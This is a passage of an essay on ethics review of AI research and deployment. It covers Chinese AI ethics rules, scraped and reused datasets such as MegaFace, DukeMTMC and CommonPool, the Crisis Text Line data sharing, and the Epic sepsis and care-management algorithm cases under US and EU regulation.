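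Health authorities can penalise hospitals and researchers that start medical research without approval, and must publish the action they take. Serious offenders go into a national database of research misconduct. The science and technology measures and the AI rules set no fines of their own but refer to penalties in other laws. Organisations investigate violations themselves, but a higher authority does so when the organisation or its leaders are under suspicion.

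The rules grant these powers but do not show how often officials use them. Published penalties would be the best evidence of enforcement, especially a penalty against a company for skipping review of an algorithm that had not yet hurt anyone.

In *Implementation Pathways for Ethics Review of Medical AI Research*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined problems in current practice from a military medical university's hospital in Chongqing. They concluded that reviews need software engineers and computer scientists as well as the usual experts. Without them, a committee may be unable to judge whether a model is fair.

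The government is still working out how to apply the AI rules. In May 2026 it started a pilot programme in provinces and cities that host national AI pilot zones, to find "practical approaches" to review, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports that in August Xin Guobin, a vice minister of industry, said officials were organising ethics review work in multiple cities.

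The breadth of the rules benefits patients because a committee can examine a private company's model and consider people who were never in its training data. But a duty that covers almost any risk to health or public order is hard to apply consistently. Committees will have thousands of harmless projects to review if companies read the duty broadly, and it will cover little beyond the listed categories if they read it narrowly.

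"Public order" also has a political meaning. CSET, in its introduction to *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, says the committees' task is to confirm that technology does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". This makes little difference to a lung cancer model, but a review of software that helps people organise a protest could protect the government from the people using it.

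## Photographs, online text and crisis conversations used as training data

China's medical research measures and the US exemption for existing records can both let a study of public data skip ethics review. Developers take much of the training data for image and language models from the web, so these exemptions affect many people who have never taken part in a hospital study.

### When public information is still private

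The Common Rule does not define "publicly available", and its exemption for such information works as if information stops being private once anyone can see it. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) describe an alternative that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity. On this view, people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and a use that breaks those norms can violate their privacy even if the information was never secret.

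A parent who posted birthday pictures on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, in 2005 expected relatives and perhaps a few strangers to see them. The parent did not expect software to measure the children's faces, and could hardly have objected in advance to a use that barely existed. Each picture was already visible, but being hard to find gave it some protection. A program that gathers millions of pictures into one file removes that protection.

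Privacy laws set different limits. Suppose Ellen Marsh's daughter had posted a photograph of Ellen in a hospital bed with her online appeal, and a developer had collected the photograph. For each law, the table assumes that Ellen lives where it applies.

| Rule | Test | Result for the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | Is the identifiable information publicly available? | Research on it is exempt, whoever posted it |
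| California's consumer privacy law | Does the business have a reasonable basis to believe that the information was lawfully made public? | Uncertain. It may depend on whether Ellen had limited who could see the picture |
| GDPR | Is there a legal basis, and does an exception allow the use of health data? | Protected. Ellen did not "manifestly" make the picture public herself |

Hong and colleagues argue that web scraping can't meet California's test, because the software collects billions of images without determining who posted each one or for whom. The argument is strong for family photographs and leaked documents but weaker for pictures from news sites, and Hong and colleagues accept that a business could claim the exception for some of these pictures. California's law also covers only for-profit businesses above a certain size, so a university that compiles a dataset can fall outside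 it.

### MegaFace

In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released a list of about 100 million photographs and videos that users had published under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated conditions. Computer scientists at the University of Washington used the list to build MegaFace, a test of face recognition at a realistic scale. Some programs that scored above 95 per cent on small collections fell to about a third when they had to find one person among a million strangers. The team later released a training set of 4.7 million photographs of about 672,000 people.

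The result was scientifically useful, and the photographs were public and openly licensed. But the licences concerned copyright, which normally belongs to the photographer, and did not show that the people pictured, some of them children, had agreed to anything.

Yahoo had shared links, so a photograph could disappear from its collection if the owner deleted it. MegaFace contained copies, and a family that took down an album could not delete the copies others had downloaded. Rogers, Baldwin and Leins (2021), in *'Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?'*, describe a similar trade-off at Twitter, which required researchers to share only the ID numbers of posts. Users kept more control, but later teams could not repeat a study exactly once some posts were no longer available.

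Companies including Google, Tencent and SenseTime tested their software on MegaFace. Many of the people whose photographs it contained did not know this until 2019, when the *New York Times* traced some of them, including a mother who had uploaded pictures of her children years earlier. The University of Washington later stopped distributing the collection.

Under the Common Rule, a review board could have found MegaFace exempt without considering who would download the pictures. An Illinois law offered more protection on paper. It requires companies to get written consent before they collect scans of facial geometry, and it lets people sue companies that don't. Illinois residents sued Amazon and Microsoft under this law over a different face dataset, which IBM had built from the same Yahoo list. A federal judge in Seattle ruled for the companies in 2022 because too little of the relevant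 conduct had taken place in Illinois.

### Duke University's camera footage

In March 2014, computer scientists at Duke University in North Carolina used eight cameras to film people walking across the campus, recording 85 minutes on each. They wanted to develop software that could follow a person from one camera's view to the next. An ethics board at Duke approved the project. In 2016 the scientists published the footage, which showed more than 2,000 people, as a dataset called DukeMTMC.

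Other researchers widely used Duke University's video dataset, including people working for Chinese surveillance companies. In 2019 the artist and researcher Adam Harvey and the *Financial Times* drew attention to these uses, and Duke took the dataset down. The university found that the research team had departed from the protocol its board approved by filming outdoors instead of indoors and by letting anyone download the footage without the required protections. Carlo Tomasi, the professor responsible, apologised to the people in the recordings.

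The board's conditions had therefore addressed the main danger, uncontrolled copying. Apparently nobody compared the public website with the protocol for about three years, although this would have taken a few minutes. By then, withdrawing DukeMTMC could do little to stop its use. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan reported in 2021 that researchers were still publishing work based on it long after its removal, often using copies or altered versions from other sites.

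### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

The conversations in the third case were private. Crisis Text Line, an American charity, lets people in distress exchange text messages with trained volunteers. In 2018 it helped set up a company, Loris.ai, to sell software that coaches customer service staff through difficult conversations. The charity shared conversation data with the company, held a stake in it and stood to receive part of its revenue.

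*Politico* reported the arrangement in January 2022. Crisis Text Line replied that it had removed identifying details and that its terms of service disclosed the sharing. First-time texters received a link to those terms. Within days the charity ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data.

There was a case for the deal, since a charity that answers suicidal teenagers needs money and software that makes call centres kinder is fairly harmless. But the terms of service were a poor justification. Rogers and colleagues note that many people, even researchers, accept such terms without reading them. Someone thinking about suicide is less able than most to study a long legal document, and refusing the terms would have meant going without help.

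Like doctors' notes, conversations can identify people even without names. Rogers and colleagues say longer passages of text are almost impossible to anonymise, partly because writing style and habitual typing errors can help identify the writer.

The charity's board approved the arrangement, but the Common Rule did not clearly require an ethics board to review it, because Loris was developing a product with private money and received the data without names. HIPAA probably did not apply either, since a free texting service does not bill insurers and so is unlikely to be a covered entity. Press coverage, a former volunteer's campaign and public anger ended the arrangement, which no regulator had stopped.

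### Data from a person and data about a person

Under the Common Rule, a human subject is someone "about whom" a researcher obtains information. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, examine how this phrase applies to people who do small paid tasks online. If a worker marks the nouns and verbs in a newspaper article, the labels come from the worker but describe the article. The data in another study were plainly about the workers, because each worker wrote seven truths and seven lies and the researchers compared how people of different ages and genders lied.

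Ethics boards disagree about the first kind of task. Under Whittier College's guidance, interviews about "things, products, or policies" may not count as human subjects research. Loyola University counts any project that interacts with participants and will publish the data, whatever the questions are about.

Kaushik and colleagues favour the narrower reading, and their argument is convincing for labels. Researchers often label data themselves, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves when they do. If everyone who supplied information to a study were a subject, every member of a laboratory would be one. Kaushik and colleagues would instead use employment law to protect workers who label data.

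A photograph of a face can count as information "about" the person shown, not merely "from" them. SACHRP rejected the argument that pictures taken from websites are only "from" people, and Kaushik and colleagues likewise point out that a study need not aim to learn about the particular individuals in it to involve human subjects. MegaFace's pictures could still escape review because they were public.

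#### Splitting collection from analysis

The wording also creates a loophole. Under the part of the definition that covers contact with people, a researcher must both obtain information about someone by interacting with them and use, study or analyse it. Two teams can divide these steps:

1. One team pays workers to write questions about short texts. It uses the questions to train a model and does not study the workers, so it may not need review.
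2. The team publishes the dataset with a code in place of each worker's name.
3. Another team downloads the dataset and studies the workers through their codes. It has met nobody and holds no identifiable private information, so it may not need review either.

A single team that did all of this would need approval. Kaushik and colleagues cite researchers who trained models on such datasets to predict which worker had written a given text, but do not suggest that anyone divided the work to avoid a board. Machine learning researchers routinely publish data for others to use, often before anyone knows what questions the data will be used to answer.

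The risk is that no ethics board checks how the workers were treated. This matters little if they wrote quiz questions, but some researchers have asked workers to provoke abusive replies from a chatbot, and the published data could show which workers were best at being offensive.

Kaushik and colleagues propose adding "releases" to the definition, so that a team would need approval if it collected information about people and planned to publish it. They recognise that a team could still split its work into two applications without publishing anything, and suggest that boards review related studies together. The amendment would help with paid workers but would not affect MegaFace, because people who download photographs from Flickr do not interact with anyone in them.

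### How often AI papers report ethics approval

Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021), in *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, tried to measure how often researchers working on language software go to an ethics board. They searched the field's main archive for six terms, including "review board", "ethics committee" and "consent form", and found 210 papers up to 2019. They then read the 58 from conferences and journals, leaving out workshops, to see what the approval was for.

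| Work that received approval | Papers out of 58 |
|---|---|
| Collecting data | 24 |
| Labelling data | 20 |
| Studies of users | 12 |
| Scraping websites or social media | 7 |
| Reusing an existing dataset | 1 |
| Building a whole system | 1 |

Some papers appear in more than one row. Fewer than 0.8 per cent of papers since 2006 had sought ethics approval, and just under 1.3 per cent of those since 2016 had done so. One of 841 papers from companies between 2012 and 2020 mentioned such approval, compared with 52 of 7,730 from universities.

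These percentages are hard to interpret, because researchers working on a faster translation algorithm may have no reason to consult a board. Others may have had approval and not mentioned it, although Santy and colleagues think this unlikely. The search may also have overstated the number of approvals, because 29 of the 210 papers mentioned a consent form but no board. The finding of only one paper on reuse is more informative, because researchers in the field routinely build on existing datasets.

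Another count avoids part of the problem because it covers only papers that used crowdworkers, so every study involved people. Kaushik and colleagues cite a survey of 703 such papers at leading language conferences from 2015 to 2020, in which 14 papers described review or exemption by a board. Many of the workers may still not have been human subjects on the narrower reading.

#### What authors tell NeurIPS

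Conferences have since added their own checks. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has authors state on a checklist whether they obtained ethics approval for research with human subjects. They can answer yes, no or "N/A", which means the paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects.

Trinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Medical Diagnostics*, made a test for AI models from 2,375 medical scans in public collections. They answered "N/A", explaining that the collections had been released under their original ethics approvals. Liu, McGrath and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Underrepresentation when Generalizing Causal Survival Estimates*, gave the same answer for de-identified data from a job-training trial and a national population survey.

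These answers follow the form's instructions, but the two cases differ. Statistical agencies prepare survey files for reuse by strangers, whereas the boards that approved the original scan collections could consider the terms of release but not projects that nobody had yet proposed.

*Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (2026) also answers "N/A", but states that no board approved its labelling work, which it treats as "minimal-risk internal research". The Common Rule applies the term "minimal risk" to research on human subjects, so it is an odd reason for saying that there were none. *FIKA-Bench* (2026) used photographs that people had contributed voluntarily, with private details removed. It "conservatively" answers no, on the grounds that the need for review depends on an institution's policy. The form therefore makes a project with voluntary contributors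 look less careful than one that reused scans from patients who may never have heard of the project.

These four papers show that an author can complete the checklist honestly without anyone having considered the new use of the data, but four papers are too few to establish how common these answers are.

### Personal documents in DataComp CommonPool

In April 2023, researchers released CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion images from the web with their captions, for training image models. The dataset's documentation in *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) states that nobody had conducted a formal ethics review. The CommonPool researchers relied on the reasoning behind an earlier dataset, LAION-5B, whose creators thought review unnecessary because they used public data and did not intervene with the people shown. The CommonPool researchers added that a NeurIPS ethics review had found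 no serious problems with LAION-5B, and that they had taken stricter precautions, such as blurring faces.

LAION-5B was a poor precedent. Its distributors took it down in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. In 2022, someone had found their own medical photographs in the dataset. According to Hong and colleagues, one of its creators replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible, because the dataset held only links.

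#### How the audit worked

In April 2025 Hong and colleagues downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries, 0.1 per cent of CommonPool. About a fifth of the links no longer worked, often because the page had gone or the website refused access. The team used software to read text inside the images and flag possible names, numbers and documents. The software raised many false alarms, so people checked the flagged images before counting them.

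They found credit cards, driving licences, passports, Social Security numbers and birth certificates. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and the caption gave the child's full name and condition.

For job applications, the team started with 3,634 images that contained words such as "résumé" or "cover letter". Of these, 805 were legible and not obviously fake. The team then looked for each applicant online and counted the document only if at least three details, such as a job title and a graduation year, matched a public profile or news story, which left 168. Scaling up that count suggests that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. Some disclosed a disability or a criminal record, and some included other people's details, such as the birth dates of the applicant's children.

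To test the face blurring, the team ran a second face detector on 100,000 random images and examined those where CommonPool's own tool had found no face. They confirmed a human face in 854 of these, or 0.85 per cent of the sample, which implies 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces in the whole dataset. Most of the faces were smaller than 400 square pixels, so many of them would be hard to recognise. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 showed a young child.

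Some applicants surely wanted employers to find their résumés, so not every document is a leak. The count also misses many cases, because the text checks focused on English and left out applicants with no public profile. The most important finding for ethics review is that precautions that sounded reasonable in the documentation failed on a very large scale, and a modest sample was enough to reveal this.

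The audit itself received little scrutiny, because the board at the researchers' institution decided that it did not involve human subjects, since the data came from the web. The decision also covered matching named applicants with their online profiles, which would count as re-identification in a hospital dataset. The researchers chose on their own to keep the images on a secure server and alter the examples they published. They have asked university boards to re-examine their exemption procedures and the scraped datasets they approved in the past.

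### Whether boards could review public datasets

Many researchers would reply that stricter review is unworkable. Language researchers alone publish hundreds of papers a year that use crowdworkers, and far more that reuse existing data. No committee can look through 12.8 billion pictures. A company without federal funding could scrape the same websites without asking anyone, so stricter review might simply move the work out of universities.

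*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people ask ChatGPT for stories, makes a related argument about WildChat, a public collection of conversations with the chatbot. The paper argues that the study did not need ethics review because the users had no reasonable expectation of privacy, and warns that without public data of this kind, such information would stay "locked inside for-profit companies". The users had agreed to the collection of their chats in return for free access, which makes this reuse easier to justify than MegaFace. The study also used a version of WildChat that leaves out some people who had asked to be removed, and it releases its own data in a form that other researchers must rebuild from the official copy.

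Hong and colleagues could audit CommonPool only because it was public, and they acknowledge that audits like theirs may encourage developers to disclose less.

These are good reasons not to review every paper that uses a public dataset, but they are much weaker reasons not to review a large dataset of identifiable people once, before its release. Users have downloaded the DataComp datasets more than 2 million times, so a check at the start would have covered far more work than later checks could. A board could ask for an audit of a random sample of the pictures instead of looking at every one. It could also ask the team to decide who may download the data and how people can have their pictures removed. Duke's experience suggests that the board should then look at what the team actually publishes.

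The worry about companies is partly justified, because only a law that covers them, such as the GDPR, can stop them from doing the same scraping in private. But light rules for universities also help companies, as when Google and Tencent used MegaFace's photographs without having to collect them. CommonPool's creators intended it for academic research, yet they released the list under a licence that allows commercial use. Reviewers could have questioned that licence before publication. Such a review would not have helped the people who wrote to Crisis Text Line, because the charity shared their conversations privately with a company and they never appeared in a public dataset.

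## Harms after deployment: sepsis alerts and a care-management algorithm

People who wrote to Crisis Text Line could object to the reuse of their own messages, but a finished model can also harm people who appear nowhere in its training data. McKay, Williams and colleagues (2023) argue in *Artificial intelligence and medical research databases* that existing review protects the people in a medical database much better than it protects the groups a model affects later.

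US hospitals used a sepsis alert and a care-management algorithm on very large numbers of patients before outside researchers found serious faults in them. Companies had built both from records of ordinary care.

### The long-range effects clause

Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule, as published in the eCFR, an ethics board weighing a study's risks and benefits should count only those that may result from the research, not those of treatment the subjects would get anyway. The board should also ignore long-range effects, such as effects on public policy.

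When researchers train a lung cancer model, the knowledge they gain is largely the model itself, and applying that knowledge means using the model on patients. SACHRP expected most boards to adopt the strict reading, under which a board would therefore ignore any group harm from the model, such as more missed cancers in women.

In *Big Health Data Research and Group Harm* (2022), Megan Doerr and Sara Meeder report less agreement among people who work in research oversight. Some treat the clause as absolute. Others think "should not" is weaker than "cannot", so a board may consider group harm to a limited extent. Some institutions set up boards that are free to consider long-range effects. Doerr and Meeder relied on experience and conversations, so they could not tell how common each view was, and they called for a survey of boards. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady, in *Institutional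 Review Board Approval*, a guide for trial researchers updated in December 2025, still warn that boards may interpret the clause differently.

The clause may have come from a fear that boards would block vital research because of its distant effects on society. Doerr and Meeder cite an interview with Albert Jonsen, a member of the commission that wrote the Belmont Report. Jonsen worried that too much emphasis on justice would lead people to justify research by its good to the community, which he called a "slippery slope". This is weak evidence of the clause's origin, because Jonsen was discussing the principle of justice. But the fear is reasonable. Without the clause, a board could refuse a study of school results because its members disliked a policy the findings might support.

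Doerr and Meeder argue that AI research on health data has made the clause out of date. Group harm is more likely when a finding becomes part of a widely used algorithm. An analysis can also sort people into groups they do not recognise, so nobody speaks for those groups. They expect that boards will rarely be justified in refusing a project because it might harm a group.

The argument is strongest where a model will go into use soon after the study. A finding about blood pressure usually passes through other studies and a guideline committee before it changes anyone's treatment. A hospital could start using its lung model within weeks of testing it, so the effects on its next patients would hardly be "long-range".

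### A narrower reading

In March 2022, SACHRP had proposed a narrower reading of the clause in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, based on how directly a harm follows from the research. The committee's example is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenagers with criminal records. The results could stigmatise these families, and SACHRP considered this a direct effect that a board should try to reduce. They might also lead officials to put such families under surveillance, but that would depend on later decisions and so fall outside the board's remit.

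It is hard to say whether harm from the lung model would count as remote. The model can harm a patient only if a hospital adopts it and a doctor relies on it when it misses a tumour, and SACHRP treats a harm that depends on a chain of events as remote. But if the study plan states that the hospital will use the model on every chest patient from January, predicting harm involves little speculation.

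Even a board that accepted the narrower reading would review few of these projects. SACHRP wanted boards to review risks to outsiders only if those risks were more than minimal. It also acknowledged that research on data that don't identify anyone can harm groups and still fall outside review. Changing the clause would not bring a lung model under review if it was trained on de-identified scans under a "not human subjects research" finding.

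In *Looking Beyond the IRB*, Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) oppose making review boards consider downstream effects, although they note that only the United States forbids its committees to do so. They argue that boards are overburdened, poorly trained and badly equipped to predict these effects. Asking for consent would not help either, because a woman can refuse to let researchers use her scan, but a hospital can still use the resulting model on her if enough other women agree to share theirs.

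### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics save lives, but the signs are easy to miss. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released a model to warn hospital staff of sepsis. Epic had built it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

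Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* in 2021. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of these stays, or 7 per cent.

The researchers measured accuracy by the "area under the curve", which is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model got 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

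With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed 1,709. The other 6,128 flags were false alarms, so about 12 per cent of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

#### Why Epic's figures looked better

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. The company used billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and treated sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders them, the order can raise the score, and the model then appears to predict what the doctor already suspected. The Michigan team removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

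Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh described the disagreement as one about definitions and did not accuse the company of a miscalculation. A single hospital is also a limited test. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of results from outside validations of the model, from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital that switched on the model without testing it locally could not have known how well it would perform there.

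The Michigan study did not show that the model had killed or injured anyone. Doctors often diagnosed sepsis without an alert. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, so its alerts could have prompted earlier antibiotics for at most 7 per cent of the sepsis patients. The likely harms were wasted time and staff learning to ignore alarms, both of which are hard to trace to a particular patient.

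#### The 2022 version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that used a different type of model and let each hospital tune it on its own old records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems already using it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

| Health system | Area under the curve | Alert score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded from the test |
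|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better than the original at all four systems, where the original scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Wong and colleagues also compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity. After accounting for each group's sepsis rate, they found no sign that the new version served any group much worse than the others.

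The last column covers patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores from that period. Including those patients, the model caught about 42 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan, compared with 60 per cent when they are left out. A warning system can't do much for people who are already septic when they arrive, but a hospital manager who read only the 60 per cent figure could expect too much of the model.

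False alarms remained common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts for the same patient, but this does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

The accuracy figures may also be slightly too high, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which the researchers used to identify suspected infection. Sepsis rates did not rise after the hospitals switched versions, so this effect was probably small. The study was not designed to test whether the new version saved lives.

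In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Four years after the Michigan study, hospitals could evidently still use the original, which outsiders had found weak, even though Epic offered a better version.

### The care-management algorithm

In the US, care-management programmes give dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with several illnesses who need more help than ordinary appointments provide. Places are limited, so hospitals and insurers use algorithms to choose whom to consider. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one that affected millions of people. They had the algorithm's scores and the medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

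The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs, age and sex, to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 per cent, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

Cost is an imperfect measure of need because, although sick people usually cost more, cost also depends on how much care they get. Suppose two patients each have four chronic illnesses. One sees specialists regularly, and the care costs $10,000 a year. The other can't get time off work, distrusts the hospital and skips appointments, so the care costs $8,200. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient lower, although that patient may need the programme more.

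The difference in this invented example is close to the real one. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. At the score that put patients into the programme automatically, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

The problem was the choice to predict cost, so checking the accuracy of the algorithm's predictions would not have revealed it. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients' care $4,995, so the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups.

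#### How much a different target would change

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. News reports often repeat that result, but the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which would not be available to any algorithm in advance.

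The researchers also trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data. Each row describes the patients whom one algorithm placed in its top 3 per cent.

| What the algorithm predicted | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
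| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

This is better evidence of what a developer could achieve. Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients but found fewer of the most expensive patients. A count of illnesses is also an imperfect measure of who would benefit from a nurse's help, but it is closer to the programme's purpose than the cost of a patient's care.

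Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random from each level of risk. Giving doctors the final say may not make a model fair, because the doctors here mostly chose among patients whom the algorithm had already ranked.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The company and the researchers then tried training the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to build improvements into a later version, so these figures describe the old algorithm and not whatever hospitals use now.

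### Who reviewed the two models

| Stage | Epic sepsis model | Care-management algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Use of old records to build it | No ethics board publicly identified | No ethics board publicly identified |
| The model before wide use | Epic tested it | The manufacturer chose the target and tested cost predictions |
| Use on patients | Hospitals decided, many without a local test | Hospitals and insurers decided |
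| Later study of how it worked | Boards at all four systems approved the 2026 study and waived consent | A board at an academic health system oversaw the study |

The later studies were probably the least dangerous step, and the only one that ethics boards definitely reviewed. Routine use of the models counted as care, not research. Light review of the studies was sensible, since nobody could have traced 227,091 patients and asked for their consent. The lack of any required outside review before the alerts started is much harder to defend.

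There is no evidence that either company exposed the people in its training records. The harm came from how the models scored patients, and better de-identification would not have prevented it. Better de-identification could even have hidden the bias in the care-management algorithm, because the researchers needed to link each patient's race, illnesses and costs to find that bias.

### Trials of models in use

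In a trial, the people researchers use a model on are human subjects, so a board can count a missed cancer or a false alarm as a risk to them. The long-range effects clause doesn't prevent this. A trial can also measure whether patients do better, which a validation on records can't show.

At MetroHealth in Ohio, researchers randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to ordinary sepsis care or the same care plus an alert to staff and pharmacists. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital. So an imperfect model can help if a pharmacist acts on its alerts. The researchers called the trial a "quality improvement initiative", a label that can mean an ethics board never reviews the project.

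Larger trials are possible. Sweden's MASAI trial assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. In results published in January 2026, cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. These results showed that screening with AI was no worse, but not that it was better.

A trial tests one version of a model in particular places, and hospitals may later change the version or the score that triggers an alert. A trial can also miss effects on patients outside it. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that, at four Polish centres, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies done without AI before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent of those done without AI afterwards. Other changes at the centres could explain the fall, but doctors may have lost some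 skill by relying on the software, which would mean it harmed patients whose colonoscopies were done without it.

### FDA review and the software Congress excluded

The FDA can stop a device from reaching the market, which no ethics board can do. It reviews test results, sometimes broken down by sex, age or race. Makers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. The agency does not decide whether patients should have had a say in the use of their records. It clears most AI devices because they are similar to a product already on sale, often without a trial of their effect on patients.

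Clinical decision support software is excluded from the FDA's device rules only if a professional can check the basis for its advice, which is difficult with an urgent alert from a secret formula. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. By then, Epic's original sepsis model had spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation. The agency authorised another company's sepsis tool in April 2024, so such reviews are feasible. It loosened the guidance in January 2026, mainly for some software that gives a doctor a single recommendation.

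The care-management algorithm probably falls outside medical device law. In 2016 Congress excluded administrative software from that law, including software for "population health management" and the "analysis of historical claims data to predict future utilization". That is almost exactly what the algorithm did. The exclusion makes sense for forecasting a hospital's budget, but it also covers software that influences which sick people get a nurse.

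FDA review would be a good check on the lung model itself but a weaker one on how the hospital sets it up. In the 2026 sepsis study, the same software had to be set to an alert score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory to catch 60 per cent of cases. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

### Transparency and civil rights rules

Since January 2025, developers of federally certified record software have had to give hospitals 31 items of information about the predictive models they supply, including the training data, the intended use and any tests of accuracy and fairness. A hospital that had seen this information about Epic's original model might have noticed the problem with billing codes.

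The rule mostly helps hospitals that have someone able to read and question the information. Patients have no right to see it. The rule also does not cover a separate company's algorithm that an insurer runs outside the certified software. In December 2025, HHS proposed dropping these "model card" requirements to reduce the burden on developers. Hospitals would then lose one of the few ways they have to find out what data a company's model was trained on.

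Since May 2025, a civil rights rule has required hospitals and insurers that take federal health money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The care-management algorithm used age and sex, so a hospital should identify it under this rule. But the algorithm did not use race, so checking its inputs would not reveal racial bias. The rule also bans discrimination through tools that do not use race, but a hospital would need to compare patients' health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, to find it.

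### Hospital AI committees

Many hospitals now have a committee that decides which models to buy and how to use them. It may include doctors, data scientists, lawyers and managers. The committee can do things that an ethics board or the FDA can't easily do. It can run a model silently on current patients before staff see any alerts, choose a suitable score for triggering alerts, check the results every few months and switch the model off.

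*Transforming sepsis management* (2025), a review of AI for sepsis, concludes that models that do well in research can perform inconsistently in practice because patients, care and data differ between hospitals. The obvious remedy is for each hospital to test models locally, but many do not. Nong and colleagues (2025) reported that 65 per cent of US hospitals in a 2023 national survey used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had tested them for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to run these tests, so patients at poorer hospitals were less protected.

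A silent test also becomes harder once staff depend on an existing alert. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both Epic versions silently side by side, but the hospitals needed working alerts for patient care.

These committees have no common legal duties. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and an industry coalition issued voluntary guidance on AI that recommends local testing and continued monitoring. A committee need not include anyone from outside the hospital, publish its decisions or ask how the developer obtained the training records. It also answers to an institution that may want the savings expected from the software. A committee with enough staff is still probably the best-placed body to assess accuracy and alert burden.

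### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates training data as well as finished products. It classes AI as high-risk if medical device law requires an outside assessment, as it normally would for a sepsis alert or a lung cancer model. The developer of a high-risk system must examine the training data for bias and document where the data came from and, for personal data, the original reason for collecting them. The Act also requires human oversight, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents.

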